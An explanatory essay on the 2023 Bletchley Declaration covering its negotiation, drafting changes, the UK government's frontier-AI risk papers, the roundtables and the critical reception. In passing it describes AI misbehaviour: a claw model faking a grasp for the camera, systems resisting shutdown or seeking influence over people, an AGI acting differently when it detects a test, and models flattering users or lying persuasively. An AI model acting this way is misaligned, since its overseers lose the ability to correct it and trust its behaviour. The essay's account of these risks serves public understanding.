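# The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and its official picture of frontier AI risk

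## How Britain convened the summit and negotiated the declaration

The Bletchley Declaration is a short, legally non-binding statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes in the Second World War. The governments acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they resolved to study the danger together. Both the United States and China agreed to the text, two weeks after the US government had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China.

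The summit came out of the alarm that followed ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, describes a year of amazement and fear at what such programs could do, with some scientists warning of a threat to humanity's existence. On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In June, on a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would hold a summit. Binding rules were never among its goals, and a September news report, *UK government outlines five objectives for AI Safety Summit*, recalls that his government had promised in March to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" on AI.

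In this discussion, frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Misuse means the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off important AI systems. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend.

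### Choosing two risks

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for further international work, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration of how safe AI could benefit the world. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, specified which harms the summit would discuss, which the objectives did not. It defined AI safety very broadly, covering physical, psychological and economic harm to anyone, deliberate or accidental. The government then considered which harms were most likely to come from frontier models, or from a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities, and kept two, misuse and loss of control.

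The organisers left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation out of the summit's scope because, they argued, other bodies were already dealing with them: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, and each country's own regulators. They did not call these harms minor, but thought a summit of about 100 people should add to that work rather than repeat it.

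This division of labour is reasonable but less principled than it looks. According to the same document, frontier models can cause the wider harms too, so the organisers were in effect sorting problems by who was already working on them. The summit's scope also widened once other people got involved. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, published on 16 October, included four roundtables on risk, one of which covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality. Cuéllar (2023), who took part as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that delegates still disagreed about how wide the agenda should be. The final declaration has a paragraph on these harms before the one on frontier AI.

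### The invitation to China

Sunak gave the negotiation to two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford. Black was a career official who had prepared G7 and G20 summits for the prime minister and, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*, had been deputy national security adviser. Clifford was a technology investor on loan to the government. They opened talks with other countries and with AI companies in the first week of September, eight weeks before the summit.

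The first public dispute was over whether to invite China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had visited Beijing on 30 August and said that isolating China would be a mistake. News then broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, one of several security rows that The Independent lists as straining relations. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted China kept out and told the Daily Mail that engagement "only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK. On 17 September, the state-run newspaper China Daily complained that Beijing might not be allowed to participate fully, in *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). Two days later Cleverly confirmed the invitation. He said Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the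 technology.

People had argued for inviting China since the summer. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, written for the research organisation GovAI, thought the summit might be a "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance. The sharpest objection came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, who wrote to him that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a meeting. The South China Morning Post quotes her letter in a piece defending the invitation. Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". After the summit he said, correctly, that the people who had predicted no agreement with China were wrong. Truss's prediction, however, was about compliance, and the declaration makes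 so few specific demands that it would be hard to catch any country breaking it.

Persuading Beijing seems to have been easier than persuading the Conservative Party. Clifford went there with other members of the summit team, and some months later, in the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford*, he compared the talks to "pushing on an open door". Chinese officials were keen for their academics and some of their companies to attend. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, he heard a presentation on the same dangers that Western safety researchers discuss, including AI systems that copy themselves without human help and the use of AI in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

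Clifford also said that the British planned a global layer of agreement, the declaration, which they expected from the start to be "thin", and a thicker layer among Western countries. He thought even the thin agreement depended on timing, because in the autumn of 2023 American export controls seemed to be working and China felt behind. He was unsure that Beijing would have agreed to the same text six months later. This is one negotiator's interpretation of the other side's motives, given after the fact, and he said he might be too pessimistic.

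### What changed in the draft

Bloomberg obtained a draft of the declaration dated 16 October, when officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted at length from the draft and from papers circulated with it. Readers can compare those quotations with the final text in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

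| Subject | Draft of 16 October and accompanying papers | Text of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| How AI is to be built and used | "must be" safe and responsible | "should be" safe and responsible |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of that harm | the "most dangerous capabilities" | the "most significant capabilities" |
| Rank of misuse and control | the "most significant" of the frontier risks | "substantial risks", which "may arise" |
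| What a control problem is | systems that "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Measuring models | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

Most of these edits are routine diplomatic softening, such as removing the word "dangerous". The change to the control passage matters more. The draft described an AI system gathering influence for itself at people's expense. The agreed wording covers that but also more mundane failures, such as a system misreading an instruction, so governments that doubted the draft's scenario could still accept the new wording. The draft also ranked misuse and loss of control above every other frontier risk, and the final text does not. It does keep the word "catastrophic" and the warning that nobody fully understands what these models can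 do.

Who asked for which change is unknown. The public record of the drafting consists of one leaked version, known through press quotations, and Clifford's recollections, which do not cover wording. There is no evidence that China, the EU or countries with their own AI companies were responsible for the softer passages. Outsiders also cannot tell when the paragraphs on developing countries were added. As late as 26 October, Sunak was still promising to "push hard" for a first international statement on the risks, according to *Rishi Sunak calls for joint global stand on AI safety*. The talks may have overrun their deadline, or he may have been holding back the result for the summit.

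### What the main parties wanted

Britain wanted to be where the world's AI models were tested. The National (2023) reported that Sunak told his cabinet the country was "uniquely placed" to lead as the third most advanced in AI, behind the United States and China. He had no plans for an AI law and said governments should understand the technology before regulating it. The week before the summit, he announced the AI Safety Institute, a state body with access to companies' unreleased models, which fitted that approach well. Britain also proposed follow-up meetings every six months and an expert panel to report on the science of AI safety.

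The Biden administration supported the summit but declined to let Britain set the terms. Days before the summit, the White House issued an executive order which, as Cuéllar describes it, required certain companies to tell the government about training runs and safety tests for models that could threaten national security. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks in a speech at the American embassy in London and announced an American safety institute. The announcement made the United States a second candidate for the role Britain wanted, but Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, promised the institute would work in formal partnership with the British one.

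The EU was close to passing its AI Act, and its institutions had held their latest round of talks on it on 24 October, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted a continuing process for cooperation on frontier safety, and it wanted the outcome of Bletchley to be consistent with the EU's own legislation. The final text allows for this by letting countries classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", wording that also suits governments that prefer to have no AI law.

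China wanted a say in writing the rules. Two weeks before the summit, it had put forward its own Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, and Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, presented the initiative at the summit's opening session, China Daily reported. His delegation asked for more representation of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, and Wu offered to help build a global framework, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). More pointedly, he defended releasing AI models openly, a practice that benefits Chinese developers and was making some Western governments increasingly nervous, and he said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*,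 reads the remark about rights as a reference to the American chip controls.

The declaration included neither point, but it did include a passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity and repeated references to inclusiveness and existing international bodies. China, Brazil, India, Kenya and other participants could be content with that. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also lists the Chinese initiative alongside South Korean, African and Latin American ones.

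### China on the second day

News reports conflict on whether China took part on 2 November. Kinnard, writing for the Associated Press, reported that China was absent. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to one of the meetings. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes the Chinese science ministry as saying that Wu attended a ministerial meeting that day, although Britain had not listed him and he was not in the group photograph.

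The official programme explains most of this, because it shows that Britain ran two meetings in parallel. Sunak chaired a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, reconvened her foreign counterparts in another room to agree next steps. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from Sunak's meeting, lists the governments as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. So Wu was at Bletchley on the second day, but he was not among the leaders and was almost certainly in Donelan's meeting. A photograph published with the ChinaTalk interview shows him and Donelan in a bilateral meeting on 2 November.

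The exclusion was probably deliberate. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be appropriate for China. Protocol may also have played a part, since Wu was junior to the people in Sunak's leaders' session. That session produced the agreement on testing AI models before release, so China was not part of that agreement. Cuéllar, who was in the session, wrote a week later that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all joined it, but the chair's list includes none of them.

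### Who agreed, and what "signed" means

On the declaration itself there is little room for dispute. The official page has the names of 28 countries:

- **Europe:** Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
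- **The Middle East and Türkiye:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

The EU is listed as a separate party, so some newspapers counted 29. Member states not listed individually take part only through the EU. Russia is not on the list.

Ministers and journalists have generally written that these governments "signed" the declaration. The British government told Parliament so a week after the summit, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its press release on the day, from the UK government (2023), described them as "agreeing", and the declaration's own page lists them as the countries "represented". The published text has no signature block and no clause on ratification or entry into force, and it never uses "shall", the usual word for treaty obligations. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage",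 and five times they qualify what they will do with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Signing the declaration meant that a government's delegation allowed its country to be named under the text. A government that later ignores the declaration may face embarrassment but cannot be taken to court for it.

Joining the declaration takes much less than joining a treaty, and New Zealand did so on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. In *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Sim called the declaration the first international agreement that both China and the United States had signed since 2018, when they joined a pact against unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. This popular comparison is misleading because the fishing pact is a treaty, with obligations in international law.

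## What the risk papers and the declaration say

On 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's speech on AI, the British government published three papers to prepare delegates for Bletchley. The main one, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper on what the leading models could do at the time and what harm they might cause. Its two annexes are an assessment of generative AI (systems that create text, images and other content) and a study of future risks by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence. According to the government press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the material drew partly on intelligence assessments, and Donelan said Britain was the first country to summarise these risks formally.

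The discussion paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent government policy or the views of the eight outside experts who commented on it, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its writers therefore had more freedom than the declaration's negotiators. The paper still includes the line about AI systems seeking influence for themselves, which the negotiators cut from the draft declaration.

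### Three kinds of harm

"Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" sorts the risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include unreliable information, lost jobs and biased decisions. Misuse includes cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns, and biological and chemical weapons. The paper also describes an "overarching risk" that people would lose trust in AI and so never enjoy its benefits.

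The risk papers made fairly modest claims about misuse in 2023. Chatbots could explain how to obtain dangerous biological and chemical materials and help design laboratory experiments, but no study had yet established whether they helped an attacker more than existing tools such as a web search. AI was already saving skilled hackers time in cyberattacks. It could also advise less skilled hackers, but only to a limited extent, because the models often made things up.

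The paper then described conditions that aggravate all of these harms. Several of these conditions stem from ignorance. Programmers write out what ordinary software should do, but developers of frontier AI specify only a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers they cannot interpret. They also cannot write down a complex goal in full, so they train models on approximate measures of what people prefer. They can test a model in only some of the situations it will meet, and models often fail in unfamiliar ones. Simple wording tricks were often enough to make a model ignore its safeguards. There were no agreed standards for safety testing.

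Competition makes this worse. A company that releases an unsafe model bears only part of the harm, much as a polluter does with carbon emissions, and one that pauses for more testing may fall behind its rivals. The risk papers also raise concerns that a few firms would dominate the market, and that nobody could monitor a model once its developer had released it openly or a thief had copied it.

### The argument about loss of control

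According to the discussion paper, people could lose control of AI by giving it away or because AI systems take it.

Giving away control starts with ordinary business decisions. Organisations adopt AI because it is cheaper than human judgement or at least as good, and users trust it too much. In one survey the paper cites, 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed its answers were always correct. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, taking decisions back becomes more expensive. Society may then drift in a direction no developer intended, and people may find it hard to stop even if they notice, as with climate change.

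The paper's evidence is that organisations were already using misaligned systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. The medical examples are weak, because a program that gives a wrong diagnosis may simply be inaccurate, without pursuing any unintended goal. They do support the narrower point that organisations keep using flawed systems when these are cheap enough.

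For AI systems to take control, they would need both the disposition to do so and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person, for instance a terrorist who gives a system the goal of preserving itself. It could also arise by accident, and here the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system pursues only the goals its developers intended.
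2. Researchers have seen systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory. In one experiment, an AI that people were training to grasp a ball learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped it.
3. Many possible goals are easier to achieve if people have less control.
4. A future system that consistently pursues its goals might therefore reduce human control without any instruction to do so.

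The first two steps are based on experiments. For the others, the writers cite a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two later works on how advanced AI might behave. In 2023, these later steps were based on reasoning about future systems, with very little observation to support them. The writers call the scenario controversial.

The risk papers had more to report on capability, though nothing that amounted to a present danger. They covered manipulation, hacking and the ability of an AI system to copy and maintain itself online. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions and lied more persuasively in simple games. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that had a built-in opinion, and many moved towards that opinion afterwards. No system could yet survive and spread by itself.

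AI agents are systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Most of those available in 2023 performed poorly, getting stuck in loops and unable to correct themselves. Four agents built on the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably list the top ten news stories on the BBC's website. This evidence was soon out of date. By June 2026, GO-Science, which had studied future risks for the summit, wrote in *AI Scenarios 2030* that advanced AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity.

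The discussion paper records at length how experts disagreed about loss of control. Many thought it very unlikely, and some thought that talking about it distracted from present harms. Others, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, feared a permanent catastrophe. Experts also disagreed about when human-level AI might arrive. In some surveys the median researcher saw a greater than 10% chance of it by 2035, but "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect it within twenty years. The government concluded only that the risks needed more research, however likely they were.

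### Judgements to 2025

The annex on generative AI, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, looks less far ahead and commits itself to more. Its authors used a fixed scale of probability, which makes their judgements unusually easy to check:

- Less skilled attackers would "almost certainly" (95–100%) be able to carry out attacks that had been beyond them.
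- Open-source models were "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025.
- Full automation of computer hacking by 2025 was "unlikely" (25–35%).

The intelligence assessments behind the papers predicted that generative AI would amplify existing dangers more than it created new ones, and would do the most harm through digital crime such as fraud, hacking and images of child sexual abuse. Threats to politics would grow to matter as much. Terrorists could use AI to plan attacks and develop weapons, but would still need physical supplies, which AI could not provide. The assessments left out military uses. They also gave no estimate for loss of control, so they do not directly support that part of the government's case, which is the most disputed.

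### GO-Science and the existential threat

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, including academics and senior people at Google DeepMind and other developers. Their estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people at most mental tasks, would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science warned that many of those who predicted an early arrival had a commercial interest in doing so, and that independent experts generally could not inspect the models.

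Its best-known finding is that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. This is a weak claim, since very little can be ruled out about a technology that does not exist yet. GO-Science added that many experts thought such a threat "highly unlikely". On the scale in the generative AI annex, those words mean a chance of 10–20%, which would be alarming for an existential threat. But GO-Science did not say it was using that scale, and elsewhere it said the same experts saw a "very low likelihood".

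It also said that, for this to happen, an AI system would need control over something important, such as weapons or financial systems, and would have to use it harmfully while defeating every attempt to stop it. GO-Science described three ways this could come about, only the first of which requires anything like a hostile machine. A misaligned system could pursue its goals against human interests and resist being switched off. One company's model could come to run so many key systems that its failure brought them all down. Or people could become dependent on systems they did not understand.

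GO-Science did not recommend putting these dangers ahead of present ones. It reasoned that many future risks would be worse versions of current ones, so work on today's harms was good preparation. It also argued that neglecting clear near-term risks to focus on unpredictable ones would be inefficient.

### Five scenarios for 2030

The study also describes five possible worlds in 2030. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, a fuller version dated 2024 but not published until April 2025, explains the method and scores each world from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

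| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine AI systems into highly autonomous agents. Attacks and accidents follow, along with rapid scientific discoveries. | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Large firms automate jobs with capable but fairly narrow systems. The systems work as intended, and the public turns against them over unemployment. | 4 | 5 | 1 |
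| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers, some of them in authoritarian states, sell moderately capable tools. Fraud, voice cloning and other misuse overwhelm the authorities. | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company releases what it calls an AGI. The system passes its safety checks, but evaluators suspect that it behaves differently when it detects a test. | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Progress is slow, errors persist and investors move on to other technologies. | 1 | 4 | 3 |

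GO-Science started from five uncertainties: the three scored in the table, how open access to AI would be, and how widely people would use it. Combining two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 possibilities. Staff discarded the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five. The office left out any mostly pleasant future and any new action by the British government because it wanted officials to test policies against difficult conditions. The scenarios are therefore gloomy by design and don't indicate how likely a bad outcome is. Still, it is striking that in papers written for a diplomatic summit, cooperation never scores above 3 and scores highest in the scenario where AI matters least. Officials across government used the scenarios widely, according to The Living Library's *AI Scenarios 2030*, an extract from the report that replaced them in 2026.

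### Who defined what

The official texts do not all define frontier AI the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that an industry body that four AI companies launched in July 2023 had counted only models that "exceed" the best existing ones. No model then on the market qualified. The British government changed the wording to "match or exceed", which included the models behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Under either definition, a model can stop counting as frontier AI when better ones appear, even though it is no safer than before.

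Narrow AI, which performs one task or a small range of them, caused more confusion. The discussion paper excludes it, citing AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, as an example. Yet a diagram in the same paper places narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as bioengineering models, within the summit's scope. In its introduction for participants, the UK government explained that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be. The declaration follows the introduction and adds "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. The addition was sensible because specialised tools could already help to engineer biological agents, and many were open source.

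The declaration also describes the two main risks differently from the press release of 26 October. The press release limited misuse to "non-state actors". The declaration drops that limit, although it never mentions military AI. The press release also referred to AI systems acting against "our intentions or values", but the declaration keeps only "human intent", perhaps because governments as different as those of China and the United States could not easily claim to share values. The declaration refers to "issues of control" and never uses the phrase "loss of control".

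### The declaration, phrase by phrase

The warning about catastrophe is one sentence in the UK government's published text of the declaration. Its opening, "There is potential for", states without a "may" that the danger exists but gives no probability or date. The sentence describes the harm as "serious, even catastrophic", and the word "even" puts catastrophe at the far end of a range. The governments did not define catastrophe, so one of them could have had a long power failure in mind and another a pandemic.

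The harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", which gives misuse and loss of control equal standing and also covers plain accidents. It would stem from "the most significant capabilities of these AI models", a phrase that places the danger in what the models can do and barely covers how carelessly people might use them. Because the declaration's definition of frontier AI includes models that match the best of the day, the sentence applies to systems already on sale in 2023. The wording therefore allows the reading that ChatGPT could cause a catastrophe, though probably few of the governments meant that.

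The declaration never uses the word "existential". Humanity can recover from a catastrophe, so the governments acknowledged a smaller danger than the one GO-Science had discussed. GO-Science had said only that the evidence could not rule out an existential threat, while the declaration asserts that the potential for catastrophe exists. The reason it gives is that the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation.

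In the paragraph on everyday harms, the governments listed human rights, fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content, among other matters, and called all of them "critically important". They also affirmed the urgency of "addressing" these problems. For frontier risks, they called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the dangers and of possible responses. This wording counts against reading the declaration as ranking catastrophe above discrimination.

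Four times the governments "resolve" to do something:

- work together, through existing international bodies and other initiatives, for AI that is safe and "human-centric"
- step up their cooperation on frontier risks and bring in more countries, in order to identify and understand those risks and "as appropriate act"
- support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety
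- keep up a global dialogue on AI and continue safety research

The declaration mostly promises research and discussion, and its only promise of action lets each government decide when action is appropriate. It also sets an agenda of building shared scientific evidence and "respective" national policies.

In the declaration, the governments affirmed that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But they only encouraged all relevant actors to be open and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company could satisfy that request by publishing a plan. The governments did not ask companies to publish test results or to hold back a model that fails.

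### The roundtables

Delegates were more outspoken in the eight roundtables held on 1 November. The UK government, as chair of the summit, published notes on them the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The notes do not represent UK policy. They also do not attribute remarks to anyone, so they show which ideas came up but not how many people supported them.

The session on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that models like GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led a discussion of sudden leaps in capability. Its summary warns that nobody can withdraw an openly released model that proves dangerous. This concern is in tension with the Chinese delegation's defence of open release at the same summit. The word "existential" does not appear in the declaration, but the notes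 from the session on society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, describe the risks of known frontier AI as an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality.

Several sessions went further than the declaration on what companies should have to do. Donelan's group agreed that company safety policies could not replace government standards and regulation, although her own government had no plans for an AI law. The scientists, led by Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wanted developers to bear the burden of proving their models safe, and they wanted off switches that nobody could remove.

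Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Participants considered current AI fairly easy to control, because it needed human prompting and was bad at long-term planning. They agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight. They also repeated GO-Science's finding about future models almost word for word.

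This cautious assessment led them to the boldest proposal in the notes, that governments might consider tighter restrictions on frontier AI, or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of its development, while researchers worked on safety and the public went on using existing systems. The notes add that such measures would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them. The next day, the chair's summary from the UK government listed eight more ambitious ideas for later summits. These included making voluntary commitments legally binding and requiring developers to prove some models safe before releasing them, but not a pause.

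## How the declaration was received and criticised

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, claimed that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He meant the whole event, including the planned scientific report, the agreement on testing models and the promise of more summits. He claimed that the declaration itself was the first international statement on the nature of AI risks, and said that the world had lacked a shared understanding of them until that week.

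The first claim is fair if it is limited to advanced AI. The OECD had adopted general principles on AI in 2019, but Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal assessment, also treats Bletchley as the first high-level political process on advanced models and their safety. The second claim is too generous. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement". Some delegates feared human extinction. Others, prominently Meta's delegation, thought the technology's downsides were fairly mild. Martin belonged to a third group, which saw a series of separate security problems that governments could manage if they thought them through. All three groups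 could accept a sentence about potential catastrophe that gave no probability, so the governments had agreed on the wording more than on a shared understanding of the risk.

People who had long worried about extreme risks were pleased all the same. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, written for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) called the declaration an "important step forward". He valued the international consensus that frontier AI could lead to catastrophe and the emphasis on developers' responsibility. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users share these worries, one commenter graded the wording "maybe B+". The commenter noted that it stopped short of AI takeover or human extinction, but thought the list of countries was very good and hoped for stronger treaties later.

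Policy analysts were most impressed by the list of signatories, which included both the United States and China. Cuéllar called the summit "a major diplomatic achievement". His praise deserves less weight because it rests partly on the testing agreement, which he wrongly thought China had joined, and because his organisation, Carnegie, had helped Britain with the summit. He is more persuasive about the personal contacts made there. Many of the digital ministers were the first in their countries to hold such a post, and they were meeting diplomats, researchers and company heads for the first time.

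Michael Frank, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argued in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that China's participation in the declaration created a common language for discussing shared interests. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, he counted nine participating countries, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. He also observed that the meeting stayed friendly because the talks on cyberattacks seemed to cover only criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, and not China itself, which worried many specialists in Washington.

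### Present harms and speculative ones

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories, who included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American union federations, accused the organisers of speculating about remote "existential risks" while AI was already hurting people. They said algorithms were firing workers and unfairly profiling loan applicants, and police were using discredited software to predict crime. Damini Satija of Amnesty made the same complaint in Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023).

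Harris gave the argument its best-known form in her embassy speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man when a faulty algorithm removed him from his healthcare plan, or for a young father when biased facial recognition put him in prison. This stretches the word a long way. But she had already granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and that these threats "demand global action", and she objected only to a definition of AI safety limited to them.

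The critics who wrote the letter had not seen the finished declaration, which answers part of their complaint. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day that its wording on rights, fairness and privacy is broad but does acknowledge the immediate concerns. However, the declaration's agenda and research network are for frontier risk, while on the wider harms the governments promised cooperation through existing bodies. The text is therefore reasonably balanced as a description of AI's dangers, but the work it sets out leans heavily towards frontier risk, as the critics feared.

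In the chair's summary, the UK government recorded the view that such a programme and work on present harms are "not mutually exclusive". Martin, who on the whole admired the summit, had good historical reason to doubt that combining them is so easy. He wrote that governments once worried about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and paid less attention to the flawed software that let thieves steal data on an industrial scale. Effort is limited, and his own field had used it badly. But this is a single analogy, and it doesn't establish whether the extreme AI risks are as remote as a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" turned out to be.

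The events of that week give the critics little support. Harris announced a safety reporting programme for AI in hospitals and $200 million from charitable foundations for causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. The EU was finishing a law on high-risk uses of AI. Britain is a weaker example because it planned no AI law for either kind of harm. In a set of reactions from the University of Oxford, one academic said that "Agreeing that AI is risky is no progress", told Britain to regulate at home first, and thought the American executive order had achieved much more.

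Bareis and Ackerl make a longer-term argument, that talk of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions and creating political "lock-in". One month's news cannot settle that. But the two sides were closer on substance than their language suggests. The letter said that tackling current harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which is almost exactly what GO-Science had told the government. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, likewise called short-term harms a preview of the long-term ones, since in both cases AI systems fail to do what people want. His point applies to unreliable models, a problem that IRIS's *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023) said the organisers had neglected, but it applies less well to an employer who uses a reliable system to treat workers badly.

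### Who was in the room

The critics were mostly right about access. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, whose member unions represent 5.5 million British workers, complained that AI was already deciding who got hired and fired and that working people had no place in the discussions. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups in town for the summit gathered at the British Library because they were not invited. By contrast, ten companies took part in the next day's session on testing, according to the chair's statement from the UK government.

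The organisers did invite some outsiders. Academics and heads of non-profits chaired several roundtables, and Carnegie had a seat in the final session with Sunak and Harris. But none of the eight chairs came from a trade union or a human rights group. The scientists' roundtable concluded that "we need to hear from the public", according to the UK government's notes.

Governments had good practical reason to invite the companies, which were spending billions on the technology, because officials could hardly test unreleased models without their cooperation. But this doesn't explain why unions were excluded.

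The more serious criticism is that companies captured the agenda. Frank reports that many in civil society saw the summit's narrow scope as a corporate takeover of AI safety. No published evidence shows that a company changed the declaration's wording, but it places only light demands on frontier developers. Lobbying could explain that, but so could the difficulty of getting 28 governments to agree on anything stricter.

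Martin raised a different problem of representation. He doubted that governments such as those of Nigeria, Brazil and India would go along with what risked looking like an Anglo-American discussion. Those governments had at least signed the declaration, while the unions and rights groups had no chance to sign it.

### The quarrel over open release

The risks of releasing AI models openly came up repeatedly in private discussions at Bletchley, according to Reuters' *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (2023). A developer that releases a model openly, as Meta had done with Llama 2, publishes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), so that anyone can run and alter it.

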